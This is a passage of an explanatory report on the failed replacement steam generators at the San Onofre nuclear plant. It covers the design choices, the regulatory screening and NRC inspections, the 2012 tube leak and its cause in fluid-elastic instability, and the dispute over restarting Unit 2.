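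Mitsubishi had a reason to stress Edison's constraints, because it had given Edison a warranty and faced the cost of the failure. But it wrote the analysis as an internal document and asked the NRC to withhold parts of it. It also acknowledged its own faults, including its failure to check the retainer bars.

Senator Boxer and Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts read the analysis more harshly. In February 2013 they wrote to the NRC that Edison and Mitsubishi had known of serious problems and "rejected enhanced safety modifications" to avoid a license amendment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison ignored safety risks at San Onofre, Sen. Boxer says* (2013). The Los Angeles Times' *San Onofre* (2013) reported that Edison denied this. Edison said that it would never install steam generators it believed to be unsafe, and that Mitsubishi had warranted the generators against defects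 for 20 years. The warranty shows that Edison expected them to last, but not why the team turned down the changes.

Edison could not leave that decision entirely to its supplier. An Edison representative had to approve every design change that Mitsubishi proposed, according to the NRC's 2012 inspection report, as quoted by Friends of the Earth. Mitsubishi described the decision on void fraction as joint.

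### Why the companies thought the tubes were safe

The team left the void fraction high and relied on the anti-vibration bars. It searched industry records for damage to tube bends and compared its design with large replacement generators at another plant designed by Combustion Engineering. In July 2005, after three operating cycles, that plant had reported wear at the bends of 22 tubes.

San Onofre's tubes would be larger and stiffer than those at the comparison plant, with 12 supports instead of 10 and shorter spans between supports. The team estimated that their potential for vibration was about 70 percent of that of the comparison plant's tubes.

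The specification also called for an effective gap of "zero" between each tube and its bars. Mitsubishi could not make the gaps exactly zero, but almost all of them had to be 0.003 inch or less. The team also avoided pressing the bars hard against the tubes, because this could dent the tubes and reduce the damping they get from sliding slightly against their supports. Standard practice favored such small gaps. The team's calculations covered the type of vibration known from earlier steam generators, but the tubes at San Onofre later failed through another type.

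Some engineers doubted FIT-III before the generators left the factory. The NRC (2013) found that Edison's staff had repeatedly questioned the program's results and its suitability. Mitsubishi had also hired consultants with experience of large steam generators, but it did not rigorously evaluate all their concerns about the program. Edison still accepted the design. In 2012, engineers established that an error in the use of FIT-III had made the flow among the tubes look slower than it was.

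Edison's staff had doubts about the program that proved faulty, and they had the authority to withhold approval. This evidence counts against the idea that Edison's supplier simply deceived it. Mitsubishi maintained that a better program would not have revealed the danger, because the industry was not looking for the type of vibration that occurred.

### The 2006 notice to the NRC

On June 7, 2006, Edison notified the NRC that it planned to replace the generators in both units under 10 CFR 50.59. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, its briefing document gave the higher number of tubes and the extra weight, and listed these main improvements:

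- a larger surface area for transferring heat
- Alloy 690 tubing
- a better design of anti-vibration bar
- better material for the tube supports
- a forged shell
- a steam nozzle built into the vessel

Edison added that the generators' height and upper diameter would stay the same and that it would not raise the plant's power. It planned to identify the related changes to the technical specifications in 2007.

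The NRC learned from the briefing about several important differences between the old and new generators almost six years before the leak, so Friends of the Earth overstated its case when it accused Edison of failing to tell the agency that the new ones were not like-for-like. But the briefing's list of improvements left out the removal of the stay cylinder and presented the new features as advantages. A reader could not have learned from that list about the high void fraction that the companies had spent much of 2005 trying to reduce.

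Edison's decision to replace its steam generators under 10 CFR 50.59 looked routine. The inspector general found in 2014 that owners of 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them this way since 1989. Only six plants had replaced theirs after a license amendment. The NRC had therefore seldom reviewed a new steam generator design before an owner installed it.

### The screening document

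Edison recorded its screening and evaluation of the replacement in an engineering package for each unit. The official version for Unit 2 is dated September 18, 2009, the month installation began. It corrected two items in an earlier version without changing the conclusion.

The screening had five parts. Edison first described the project, including physical differences between the old and new generators, new values for major design parameters and the methods of evaluation in the safety analysis report. It then answered five questions to decide whether any of these differences needed an evaluation. The remaining parts gave the conclusion, the references and a summary.

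Edison concluded that the replacement was adverse and therefore needed an evaluation. But it sent only three items forward, all of them methods of evaluation.

| What engineers calculated | Original method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Stresses in the steam generators | A computer program called ANSYS | A different program, ABAQUS |
| Effect of an earthquake on the parts inside the reactor vessel | The method in one technical report | The method in another technical report |
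| Stresses on tubes with thinned walls | Several programs, with major accidents treated separately | ANSYS and hand calculations, with the accidents combined into one worst case |

The third item contained several changes. For a broken steam line, engineers had used a program called CEFLASH to calculate how steam and energy would escape. They now calculated the effect by hand, using the greatest pressure difference across the tube wall. For a loss of cooling water, they had used a program called STRUDL to find how the tubes would move, then ANSYS to find the stresses, but now used ANSYS for both.

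In the evaluation, Edison had to check these items against the eight criteria. It marked the first seven not applicable because they concern physical changes. For the eighth, on methods of evaluation, it answered "no" and gave its reasons. It concluded that it could install the generators without a license amendment.

### Replacing ANSYS with ABAQUS

Engineers use both programs to calculate how a metal part responds to pressure, heat and other loads. They divide a model of the part into many small pieces, and the program works out how each piece deforms and how much stress it carries.

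To justify the substitution, Edison cited sample problems with known theoretical solutions. Each program's results were within 1 percent of those solutions and of the other program's results.

Under criterion 8, such close agreement can justify revising part of a method, but replacing the whole method depends on whether the NRC has already approved the new one.

Edison treated the switch to ABAQUS as a change to one element of a method, so it relied on the 1 percent comparison and did not say whether the NRC had approved the program for this use. NRC inspectors later decided this was the wrong category. Edison treated the switch from STRUDL and ANSYS to ANSYS alone as a change of method, but again did not mention NRC approval.

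The comparison also had little to do with the eventual failure, because ABAQUS calculated stresses in metal. FIT-III, which calculated the flow of steam and water around the tubes, was not among the three items Edison evaluated.

### How the physical redesign escaped evaluation

Edison had screened out the physical changes before it reached the eight criteria. It had listed many of them in the first part of the document, but had judged that none could worsen a design function. Its wording helps explain why, as it described the new materials as a "vast improvement" in resistance to corrosion and wear, and other differences as "functional improvements".

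Individually, many of San Onofre's changes could seem purely beneficial and so screen out. The alloy was more resistant to cracking, the bends had more supports, and the central region of fast flow was gone. But some improvements had drawbacks elsewhere. The better alloy needed more surface area, and the extra tubes led to longer, thinner retainer bars. Under the industry's guide, such mixed effects require an evaluation.

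If Edison had sent the physical design to evaluation, it would have had to answer more relevant questions, including whether the new design made a tube rupture more than minimally more frequent (Criterion 1) and whether the tubes or their supports were more likely to malfunction (Criterion 2). To answer them, the company might have had to explain in writing why it was acceptable for the void fraction to be higher than in Mitsubishi's earlier designs.

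An evaluation probably would still have led to a "no", because the joint team believed that its tubes were less prone to vibration than those at the comparison plant, and under the guide an increase in likelihood counts only if engineers can discern it. The evaluation would have put the reasoning on record for someone else to question, but the faulty flow calculation would have supported the same conclusion.

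Edison's procedures also made a Nuclear Oversight Board, which reported to the plant's management, responsible for reviewing the quality of evaluations. The package still went ahead with the physical changes screened out.

### The 2009 inspection

The NRC had a chance to question the package before the generators went into service. From August 24 to September 4, 2009, three inspectors from its regional office in Texas carried out the three-yearly inspection of Edison's 10 CFR 50.59 decisions. They reviewed 12 permanent modifications, 15 changes that Edison had screened out and eight evaluations, including the Unit 2 steam generator package.

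The team leader and one inspector had become fully qualified about 14 months earlier. The third was still completing his qualification. NRC guidance allowed 172 to 212 hours for the whole inspection, an average of five to six hours per item.

The inspector assigned to the steam generators had joined the inspection program straight from college, and this was about his second such inspection. He later told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that he had spent two to three days on the package, with help from colleagues. He recalled that they had gone through the screening "line by line" and had asked Edison's engineers for more information about the items that went to evaluation.

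He remembered discussing the 1 percent comparison. No one on the team was an expert in ANSYS or ABAQUS, but he said they would have asked for evidence for the figure. He usually reviewed the safety analysis report by searching each chapter for "steam generator" and reading the relevant passages. This could find text that Edison had failed to update, but it could miss an effect described under another name.

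The team found no problems. In a report dated November 5, 2009, the NRC said its inspectors had verified that Edison had "appropriately concluded" it could make the changes without a license amendment. The report listed the steam generator package by number but not what the inspectors had checked in it, because the agency did not record favorable findings in such reports. Five years later, the inspector general's staff had to rely largely on the inspectors' memories. The team leader could not recall whether the steam generators had been in the sample, and the third inspector did not remember taking part in the inspection.

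In March 2010 the NRC reported on its separate inspection of the Unit 2 replacement project. It relied partly on the earlier review in reporting no significant findings on the project's design and planning.

Guidance for that larger inspection allotted 350 hours, according to a former deputy head of the regional office. Only about 60 of those hours were for the design, including the 50.59 review. Much of the rest was for checking physical work, such as opening the containment building, moving the generators and resealing the building. He recalled that managers had once treated steam generator replacements as major events and discussed the inspection plans at several levels, but he thought the inspections had become routine by the time of San Onofre.

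The 2009 review was also late. Unit 2's new generators had been at the site since February, and installation began the month the inspectors left. The inspectors could still have objected, but Edison would have had to delay an outage and seek permission for equipment it had already bought.

### Manufacture and installation

Mitsubishi had finished making the Unit 2 generators in April 2008, and they passed their pressure tests. Inspectors from AREVA, a French nuclear company, checked the tubes in Japan and again at San Onofre, and found no changes from the voyage. Edison installed the generators during an outage from September 2009 to April 2010, and Unit 2 returned to power on April 13.

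The Unit 3 generators took longer. In March 2009, after a pressure test, workers found cracks in the welds around the divider plate, which separates the incoming and outgoing water at the bottom of each generator. Mitsubishi traced the cracks to a new way of preparing the metal for welding, which left carbon deposits that made the metal too hard. Repairs took until the spring of 2010, and the generators reached San Onofre that October.

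NRC inspectors reviewed Edison's plant modifications again in December 2010 and the steam generator installation in May 2011, but neither team selected the Unit 3 generators for its sample of 50.59 decisions. The agency reported no problems with the replacement.

Mitsubishi used its experience with Unit 2 to make the anti-vibration bars for Unit 3 more precisely. It pressed them with greater force to reduce twisting, which made the gaps between bars and tubes more uniform. Edison finished installing the Unit 3 generators in February 2011, and the unit returned to power on February 18.

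## The tube leak and its physical cause, 2012

### The leak on January 31

On January 31, 2012, San Onofre Unit 3 was running at full power and Unit 2 was out of service for refueling. At 3:05 p.m. an alarm in Unit 3's control room warned of radiation in the gases drawn off the condenser. A monitor on the water that drains continuously from the steam generators then set off a second alarm. According to the NRC's inspection team, the operators calculated that about 75 gallons of radioactive primary water a day were leaking into one of the unit's two steam generators.

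The license allowed a leak of up to 150 gallons a day. At 4:10 p.m. the operators found that the leak rate was rising by more than 30 gallons a day every hour, which would have taken it past the limit within two and a half hours. The plant's procedures required a rapid shutdown. The operators reduced power to about 35 percent, stopped the reactor at 5:31 p.m. and isolated the leaking steam generator at 6:00. The reactor reached cold shutdown on February 2.

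Edison estimated that the escaping gases, mainly argon and xenon, gave a member of the public a dose of about 0.00005 millirem. NRC radiation specialists confirmed the estimate. The legal limit is 100 millirem a year, about two million times as much.

Unit 3 may have shown earlier signs of trouble. Sensors that listen for loose metal had set off about 30 valid alarms there since the new generators started up, when no temperature change could explain them. Unit 2 had no similar pattern. Southern California Edison's engineers noticed the trend on January 20, eleven days before the leak, and assigned further work. After the shutdown, the American reactor manufacturer Westinghouse examined some of the signals and found them similar to the sounds a steam generator makes as it heats up or cools down, although Unit 3 had been running steadily at the time. The sensors were low on the generators,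 far from the tube bends, and the NRC team did not determine what caused the alarms. Edison concluded in its root cause evaluation that it had no practical opportunity to find the damage before the leak.

### Damage in all four generators

On February 12 Edison began inspecting Unit 3 with eddy current probes, which travel through a tube and detect thin metal from changes in an electrical signal. The leak came from a worn strip about 30 inches long in the bend of one tube, between its supports, where the nearest solid object was another tube. Edison then tested all 19,454 tubes in the unit and found hundreds that had rubbed against their neighbors.

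Edison had already begun its first inspection of Unit 2's new generators. The standard probe found no tubes that had worn against each other, even when analysts rechecked the Unit 2 data for the region that was damaged in Unit 3. Edison then used a more sensitive probe on about 1,300 tubes in each Unit 2 generator. This probe found one pair of tubes that had worn against each other, to a depth of about 14 percent of the wall thickness.

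In the table, the counts for each type of wear come from Edison's root cause evaluation, and the last three rows come from a news release by the NRC (2012). Many tubes had more than one type of wear.

| Number of tubes | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Worn against other tubes | 2 | 326 |
| Worn against anti-vibration bars | 1,399 | 1,767 |
| Worn against support plates | 299 | 463 |
| Worn against retainer bars | 6 | 4 |
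| With wear of any kind | 1,595 | 1,806 |
| With wear deeper than 35 percent of the wall | 6 | 381 |
| Plugged | 510 | 807 |

San Onofre's technical specifications required Edison to plug a tube once it had lost 35 percent of its wall thickness. Most of the tubes Edison plugged had lost less than that. It plugged them as a precaution, either because they seemed likely to start hitting neighboring tubes or because they touched a retainer bar.

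Edison attributed most of the wear at the anti-vibration bars outside the group of colliding tubes to turbulence, which shakes tubes at random. Large replacement generators from another manufacturer had shown similar wear, and in the industry's experience it slows with time. The wear at the retainer bars came from the bars themselves vibrating against the tubes. They were about 24 inches long, compared with 7 to 13 inches in other designs. The NRC found that Edison had questioned the lack of a vibration analysis for these bars during the design. Edison then accepted, without an independent check, Mitsubishi's answer that the bars would not touch the tubes.

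In March, AREVA pumped water into 129 badly worn tubes in Unit 3 and raised the pressure in steps. Each tube had to withstand 5,300 pounds per square inch, which is three times the normal operating pressure difference, adjusted because the metal was tested cold. Eight tubes failed, meaning they leaked faster than the pump could refill them. All eight were in the generator that had leaked in January.

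The tube that had leaked failed at 2,874 pounds per square inch. Two others failed at 3,180 and 3,268, close to the 3,200 used to represent a main steam line break. The remaining five reached at least 4,732. All 56 tubes tested in Unit 3's other generator passed. A Unit 2 tube also passed, though a retainer bar had worn away 90 percent of its wall thickness, but only over a short length.

The NRC team called the loss of tube strength a serious safety issue, even though the radiation dose was tiny. The tubes must survive a steam line break, and some of these might not have. An NRC risk analyst also noted that the first sign of the damage could have been a full rupture instead of a small leak.

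### Fluid-elastic instability

Edison's investigators began with 21 possible causes. By May 2012 they had concluded that fluid-elastic instability had driven the tubes into one another, and Mitsubishi and the NRC team agreed. The tubes were about a quarter of an inch apart, too far for turbulence alone to have made them collide. The damaged tubes were clustered near the center of each Unit 3 generator.

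Turbulent vibration grows gradually as the flow gets faster. Fluid-elastic instability starts abruptly at a critical speed. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Supplemental Technical Evaluation Report* describes how it develops in a bundle of tubes:

1. One tube moves slightly out of position.
2. This changes the flow around it, and with it the forces on the neighboring tubes.
3. The neighbors move in response, and the tubes begin to vibrate in a coordinated way that draws energy from the flow.
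4. Damping, such as friction at the supports and resistance from the surrounding water, removes energy from the vibration.
5. If the flow supplies energy faster than damping removes it, the vibration grows, often until the tubes hit each other.

Engineers estimate the critical speed with a relation based on the work of H. J. Connors, a researcher at Westinghouse:

U_c = K × f × D × √(m × δ / (ρ × D²))

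The symbols have these meanings:

- U_c is the critical speed of the flow across the tube.
- K is the critical factor, a number that engineers obtain from experiments. It depends on the arrangement of the tubes, the fluid and the direction of vibration.
- f is the tube's natural frequency, the number of times a second it would vibrate if something struck it. A stiffer or better supported tube has a higher natural frequency.
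- D is the tube's outside diameter.
- m is the tube's average mass per unit of length.
- δ is the damping term, which measures how quickly a vibration dies away.
- ρ is the density of the fluid outside the tube.

The two D's cancel, which leaves U_c = K × f × √(m × δ / ρ). Designers divide the actual flow speed by the critical speed to get the stability ratio. The tube should be stable if the ratio is below 1.

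A high void fraction raises the stability ratio. Steam is much less dense than water, so a mixture with more steam has to move faster to carry the same mass through the same gaps. The lower density also raises the critical speed, but by less, because the critical speed varies with the inverse square root of density. If the density halves and the mass flow stays the same, the actual speed doubles while the critical speed rises by only about 41 percent.

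Steam also reduces damping. At lower void fractions, a thin film of water between a tube and its support cushions the tube's movement, and the mixture of steam and water around the tube resists it. When almost all of the volume is steam, the film largely disappears and the mixture offers little resistance.

Mitsubishi had assumed a damping ratio of 1.5 percent (δ is about 6.3 times this ratio). An American engineering code recommends that value for liquid or wet steam, but only 0.5 percent for gas. Edison's investigators thought the mixture around the damaged tubes was much closer to a gas. In the Connors relation, reducing the damping ratio from 1.5 to 0.5 percent lowers the critical speed by about 42 percent.

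### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe San Onofre. A tube has a critical factor of 5, a natural frequency of 20 cycles a second and a mass of 0.9 kilograms per meter. The designers assume a damping term of 0.10. Their program predicts a flow of 2.0 meters per second and a density of 100 kilograms per cubic meter, so the critical speed is:

5 × 20 × √(0.9 × 0.10 / 100) = 3.0 meters per second

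The stability ratio is 2.0 divided by 3.0, or 0.67, so the tube passes. But the real mixture contains more steam than the program predicted. Its density is only 36 kilograms per cubic meter, and it crosses the tube at 5.5 meters per second.

| | Predicted flow | True flow | True flow with less damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow speed (meters per second) | 2.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Density (kilograms per cubic meter) | 100 | 36 | 36 |
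| Damping term | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.064 |
| Critical speed (meters per second) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Stability ratio | 0.67 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Result | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The weight of fluid crossing the tube is almost the same in all three cases. The designers in this example could have calculated the total flow through the generator correctly and still missed the instability, because they had the wrong proportion of steam.

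### Why the tubes moved within the plane of their bends

Each tube bend lay in a vertical plane, like a croquet hoop. It could vibrate out of the plane, tipping forward and back, or within the plane, swaying from side to side along its width. The anti-vibration bars lay against the front and back of the bends. They blocked movement out of the plane, but only friction resisted movement within it.

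The wear marks showed that the tubes had moved in the plane of their bends. The marks were on the inner and outer edges of the bends, a quarter turn around the tube from where the bars touched it. AREVA mapped them and found that each mark on the outer edge of a bend matched one on the inner edge of the next bend in the same plane. The deepest wear was about halfway up each side of the bend, where tubes would collide if they swayed in the simplest way possible, held by the top support plates but not by any of the bars.

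Designers had not guarded against in-plane vibration because they expected out-of-plane vibration to begin first. A bend with the same number of working supports in both directions is stiffer within its plane, so its natural frequency is higher in that direction. Mitsubishi also estimated from experiments that the critical factor for San Onofre's tubes was at least 50 percent higher within the plane. Both differences raise the critical speed for in-plane vibration, so a design that prevented out-of-plane vibration seemed certain to prevent in-plane vibration too.

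At San Onofre, the gaps between tubes and bars were so small that the tubes could hardly move out of the plane, but the bars pressed on the tubes too lightly to hold them within it. Within the plane, the damaged tubes behaved as if all 12 supports were missing, which lowered their natural frequency and therefore the critical speed. The companies had intended the small gaps and light contact, but this design left the bends free to sway within the plane.

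The NRC inspectors accepted that in-plane vibration was a new problem. They wrote that designers had not considered it for any steam generator because none in operation had shown it. San Onofre was the first American plant where it was severe enough to make tubes collide.

Experiments have since shown that whether the designers' assumption holds depends on how closely the tubes are packed. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries cites three studies published between 2006 and 2012, after the companies had settled the main design. When the distance between the centers of neighboring tubes was 1.5 times their diameter, in-plane instability began at 2.7 times the speed needed for out-of-plane instability. The multiple was 1.7 at a spacing ratio of 1.37 and about 0.7 at a ratio of 1.2, where in-plane instability began first. San Onofre's ratio was 1.33 in most of the bundle and somewhat higher in the bends,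 so with equal supports the assumption should still have held there.

### Why Unit 3 fared worse than Unit 2

The two units had the same design and almost the same flow. Unit 3's primary water was about 4°F hotter, but the NRC team calculated that this made no significant difference and, if anything, slightly reduced the risk. Unit 3 had also run for only a little over half as long as Unit 2. The team therefore concluded that the supports in Unit 3 must have been much less effective at stopping the tubes from vibrating.

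Mitsubishi's explanation was that it had built Unit 3 more precisely. That unit had straighter bars and rounder, more evenly spaced tubes. Workers had to adjust the bends of 655 tubes in Unit 2 to correct their spacing, but only 281 in Unit 3. The irregular parts in Unit 2 pressed against each other in many places, which accidentally helped hold the tubes still. Mitsubishi simulated the assembly of the generators from manufacturing records and estimated that the average contact force in Unit 2 was about twice that in Unit 3.

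Some physical evidence supports this. The Unit 2 tubes had more of the tiny marks that bars leave when they press against tubes. But engineers could not measure the contact forces directly, and after assembly they could measure the gaps only around the outermost tubes. The estimate of a twofold difference therefore depends on Mitsubishi's simulation. The NRC team accepted that manufacturing changes had reduced the contact forces, and found that Mitsubishi had not considered how greater precision might affect the gaps once the generators were hot.

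Mitsubishi also proposed that heat and the pressure of the flow spread the bends apart during operation, an effect it called "flowering", which loosened their contact with the bars. Edison's outside experts questioned the analysis, and in May 2012 Edison listed flowering only as a possible contributor.

The companies and the NRC team disagreed more clearly about the repair of the Unit 3 divider plates. To fix the cracked welds, workers had cut off the bottom of each generator, reheated the metal and turned the generator about 300 extra times. The NRC team called this repair the only major difference between the units. It criticized Mitsubishi for not fully studying how the repair affected the tubes and for not checking the tube clearances afterward.

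Edison and Mitsubishi thought the repair was an unlikely cause. Mitsubishi calculated that all the extra turns combined would have changed the gaps at the center of the bundle by less than a thousandth of a millimeter. One pair of tubes in Unit 2 had also rubbed together, even though Unit 2 had no such repair. The repair was therefore unlikely to have been the main cause, but without measurements from before and after it, nobody could rule out a smaller effect. The NRC team also looked into rougher handling of the Unit 3 generators during shipping and found no link to the wear.

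The NRC team believed that Unit 2 was susceptible to the same instability because its flow was the same, but Westinghouse thought the pair of tubes in Unit 2 might have been so close together that ordinary vibration made them touch. Their wear marks at the bars were no wider than the bars, whereas tubes that swayed within the plane in Unit 3 had often left longer marks. Mitsubishi likewise noted that the two tubes touched at only one point and had no wear at the top support plate.

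Edison's root cause evaluation did not examine Westinghouse's explanation, as NRC inspectors later pointed out. That explanation affected the case for restarting Unit 2, because if a manufacturing fault had caused the tubes to touch, their contact would be little evidence of whether the others were close to instability.

### The error in FIT-III

Mitsubishi checked its design with a chain of programs. One calculated overall conditions in the generator, and FIT-III used the results to calculate the speed and density of the flow at each point among the tubes. A third program, FIVATS, calculated the stability ratios from these figures. Edison reported that the highest ratio in the design calculations was 0.24, while the NRC team said that none exceeded 0.5. Either figure seemed to leave a large margin below 1.

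After the leak, engineers checked the flow figures with ATHOS, which the American power industry's research institute had developed in the 1980s, and got very different results.

| Result | FIT-III | ATHOS |
|---|---|---|
| Highest void fraction | 95 percent | 99.6 percent |
| Highest share of steam by weight | 67 percent | 91 percent |
| Highest speed at one tube covered by three analyses | 2.5 meters per second | 5.2 (NRC) and 5.6 (Mitsubishi) meters per second |

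At the higher void fraction, water filled only 0.4 percent of the volume instead of 5 percent. The NRC concluded in 2013 that FIT-III had underestimated flow speeds in the bends by a factor of 2.5 to 3 and overestimated densities by a similar factor. The two errors partly offset each other in the Connors relation, so the stability ratios came out 20 to 40 percent too low. Separate analyses by Westinghouse and AREVA also found much faster flow than FIT-III had predicted.

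The NRC traced the low speeds to the way Mitsubishi had used FIT-III's results. Fluid speeds up as it passes through the gaps between tubes, by an amount that depends on how the tubes are arranged. Mitsubishi had not properly adjusted the speeds for San Onofre's triangular arrangement. It multiplied them by 1.5 and told the NRC team that this was an extra safety margin, but the team found that the calculation needed this multiplier just to match test data.

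Several checks that might have caught the error were weak or missing. Mitsubishi had compared FIT-III with measurements from a French test facility, and according to a 2002 report, both FIT-III and ATHOS agreed well with them. The NRC team received too little information to judge that comparison and was not convinced that Mitsubishi had tested FIT-III adequately. Mitsubishi did not build a test model of the San Onofre design. The team found no fault in FIVATS, so checking that program would not have revealed that the flow figures fed into it were wrong.

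Edison's specification for the generators did not mention fluid-elastic instability or set a limit on the stability ratio. Early doubts about FIT-III did not lead either company to find the error. The NRC's approval process for computer programs would not have caught it, because engineers did not use flow programs of this kind for the plant's safety analysis. The agency had never reviewed ATHOS either.

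The companies and the NRC differed on how much the error mattered. Some evidence supports Mitsubishi's position that better flow figures would not have revealed the danger. Even with ATHOS, neither Mitsubishi nor Westinghouse calculated a stability ratio above 1 when they assumed every support worked. They had to revise the Connors relation for in-plane movement and assume that several neighboring supports had stopped working to predict the instability that occurred.

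But Mitsubishi's design test required the tubes to remain stable with one of the 12 supports inactive. Using the ATHOS figures, the NRC found that some tubes failed that test. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier numbers, since correcting a ratio of 0.5 for a 40 percent underestimate gives only about 0.83. The new calculation may have changed other values too, such as damping.

If the NRC is right, Mitsubishi would have seen from accurate flow figures that its design failed a test it already used. The company would then have had to make the flow less severe or improve the supports. A wetter, slower flow would have reduced the risk of vibration in both directions, even if nobody had considered movement within the plane. Changing only the supports might not have helped, because bars that blocked movement out of the plane more firmly could still have left the tubes free to move within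 it.

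## The failed restart and the plant's closure, 2012 to 2013

### The confirmatory action letter

By late March 2012 both reactors were idle, eight tubes in Unit 3 had failed their pressure tests, and nobody had established why the tubes were hitting each other. On March 23 Edison wrote to the NRC listing what it would do before restarting either unit. Four days later Elmo Collins, the head of the agency's regional office in Texas, confirmed these commitments in a confirmatory action letter. The NRC uses such letters to document steps an owner has agreed to take to address a significant safety concern. A letter is quicker than an order, and the agency can still issue an order if the owner does not follow through.

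Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Confirmatory Action Letter* (2012), neither unit could restart until the agency had reviewed Edison's work and given permission in writing. For Unit 2, Edison had to:

- find out why the tubes in Unit 3 had worn against each other
- take steps to keep the same causes from damaging the tubes in Unit 2
- set inspections or operating limits, including a shutdown partway through the fuel cycle to check the tubes
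- explain why there was "reasonable assurance" that the unit would run safely

The conditions for Unit 3 were similar, but Edison never submitted a restart plan for it. In August 2012 the company announced that it would remove the reactor's fuel, and it later estimated that NRC approval for Unit 3 was several years away.

The NRC held public meetings during its review. But a confirmatory action letter, unlike a license amendment, does not in itself give anyone the right to a formal hearing, and the dispute later centered on this difference.

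### The plan to run Unit 2 at 70 percent power

Edison answered the letter on October 3, 2012. Dietrich (2012), writing for the company in *Confirmatory Action Letter*, said Unit 2 would run at no more than 70 percent power and shut down for a full tube inspection within 150 days of operation. Edison had already plugged the Unit 2 tubes that seemed most likely to hit their neighbors. It also promised more sensitive radiation detectors on the steam lines so that operators would notice a leak sooner.

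The case for lower power was based on the flow around the tube bends. At lower power, less water boils, so the mixture of steam and water at the top of the steam generator is wetter and moves more slowly. Both changes make fluid-elastic instability less likely.

Edison compared San Onofre with five plants that had similar steam generators but no tube-to-tube wear. It studied one of them, which it called Plant A, in detail because its tubes had the same diameter and spacing as San Onofre's and the plant ran at a similar power. An outside expert calculated the peak values below for the company.

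| | San Onofre at 100 percent power | San Onofre at 70 percent power | Plant A at 100 percent power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void fraction | 99.4 percent | 91.1 percent | 98.5 percent |
| Share of steam by weight | 87.6 percent | 31.2 percent | 73.4 percent |
| Flow speed (meters per second) | 6.7 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Dynamic pressure (newtons per square meter) | 4,140 | 2,430 | 4,220 |

In the driest part of the generator, water filled only 0.6 percent of the space at full power and would fill 8.9 percent, about 15 times as much, at 70 percent power. Edison found that tubes had worn against each other only where the void fraction, the share of space filled by steam, exceeded 99.3 percent. Separate calculations by Mitsubishi and Westinghouse gave similar reductions in void fraction and speed.

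Dynamic pressure here is the density of the mixture multiplied by the square of its speed. In the Connors relation, the stability ratio varies with the square root of dynamic pressure. The fall from 4,140 to 2,430 would lower the ratio by about 23 percent if nothing else changed. Better damping would lower it further.

The dynamic pressure at Plant A was slightly higher than at San Onofre, yet Plant A's tubes had not collided. The force of the flow therefore cannot explain the difference, so damping and how tightly the anti-vibration bars held the tubes must have mattered a great deal. Running at lower power would improve the damping but would not tighten the bars.

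Edison hired AREVA, Westinghouse and Intertek/APTECH to assess the plan by different methods. Each concluded that the tubes would stay sound at 70 percent power for more than 150 days.

### Objections to the plan

Nine days after Edison submitted the plan, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sent the NRC his objections. In *San Onofre Unit 2 Steam Generator Root Cause Report* (2012), he praised the agency for insisting on an explanation of the damage before any restart. But he pointed out that Edison had only promised to stay within the 70 percent limit. The license still allowed full power, and the NRC could not penalize the company for breaking a promise. He wanted the agency to put both the power limit and the 150-day limit into an order.

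Lochbaum also thought that a single comparison plant was weak evidence. Inspectors using the standard probe had roughly a 63 to 97 percent chance of detecting wear as shallow as Unit 2's, so they could have missed some at Plant A. Edison had found its own pair of worn tubes in Unit 2 only because it looked more closely after the damage in Unit 3. He added that the company had given no reason for choosing 150 days over 120 or 160. Edison later answered that its analyses supported a much longer period, which explains why 150 days might be cautious but not why the company chose that number.

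John Large, a British engineer working for Friends of the Earth, argued in *Declaration of John Large* (2013) that even if lower power stopped the instability, turbulence would keep rubbing the tubes against their supports. Some existing wear marks could also act as notches where cracks might start. A probe inside a tube can measure how much metal is missing but not how sharp a notch is, so Large doubted that the usual limit of 35 percent wear was a reliable guide for these tubes.

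Gregory Jaczko, who chaired the NRC until 2012, objected to the general approach at a seminar in June 2013, saying that Edison should modify the design so that the plant could run at its licensed power, according to a news story reproduced in Hawkins's email to the NRC, *SONGS Shutdown not due to ASLB and Public hearings* (2013). Edison had set up a team to plan long-term repairs, but the company's proposal for Unit 2 did not include any.

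### Was lower power a change to the license?

San Onofre's technical specifications required the steam generator tubes to keep their strength "over the full range of normal operating conditions", and the license defined full power as 3,438 megawatts of heat. If the tubes were safe only up to 70 percent of that, Unit 2 arguably did not meet its license, so even running it at lower power might need permission.

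Friends of the Earth had asked for a hearing on the restart in June 2012. In November the NRC's commissioners sent the group's complaint about the earlier replacement of the steam generators to the agency's staff. They asked a licensing board to decide whether the confirmatory action letter amounted to a license amendment.

Meanwhile the staff kept reviewing the restart plan and sent Edison more than 70 requests for information. In March 2013 the company submitted an analysis concluding that Unit 2's tubes would remain sound for another 11 months at full power, more than twice as long as the planned run. Edison could therefore argue that it already complied with the specification. But at the board's hearing on March 22 the company said that it might apply for an amendment anyway, as the quickest way to resolve a question from the staff.

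Edison applied for the amendment on April 5. The amendment would have added two footnotes to the license for the next fuel cycle, which would last 18 to 24 months. One would have limited Unit 2 to 70 percent power, making the limit legally binding, as Lochbaum had wanted. The other would have required Edison to demonstrate the strength of the tubes only up to that power level.

The NRC proposed to find that the amendment involved no significant hazards consideration, which would have let it issue the amendment before holding any hearing. Two environmental groups, Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), opposed this finding. The NRC said the amendment would not by itself authorize a restart. The staff still had to finish its inspections and its technical review of the tubes.

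### The licensing board's ruling

On May 13, 2013, the three judges of the board ruled in favor of Friends of the Earth. Edison and the NRC staff had argued that the board should look only at the four-page letter of March 2012, which changed nothing in the license. The board examined the whole process that the letter had started, including the plan to restart Unit 2. In the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2013), it gave three independent reasons why approving that plan would in effect amend the license:

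1. Edison would be running Unit 2 without being able to meet the technical specification on tube strength, which applied up to full power.
2. The safety analysis report assumed that the design ruled out damaging vibration. Unit 3 had shown that this assumption was wrong for the new generators, so running them would go beyond what the license covered.
3. The restart would be a test or experiment that needed an amendment under 10 CFR 50.59. Edison would run the unit for a limited time and then inspect the tubes to see whether its theory was right.

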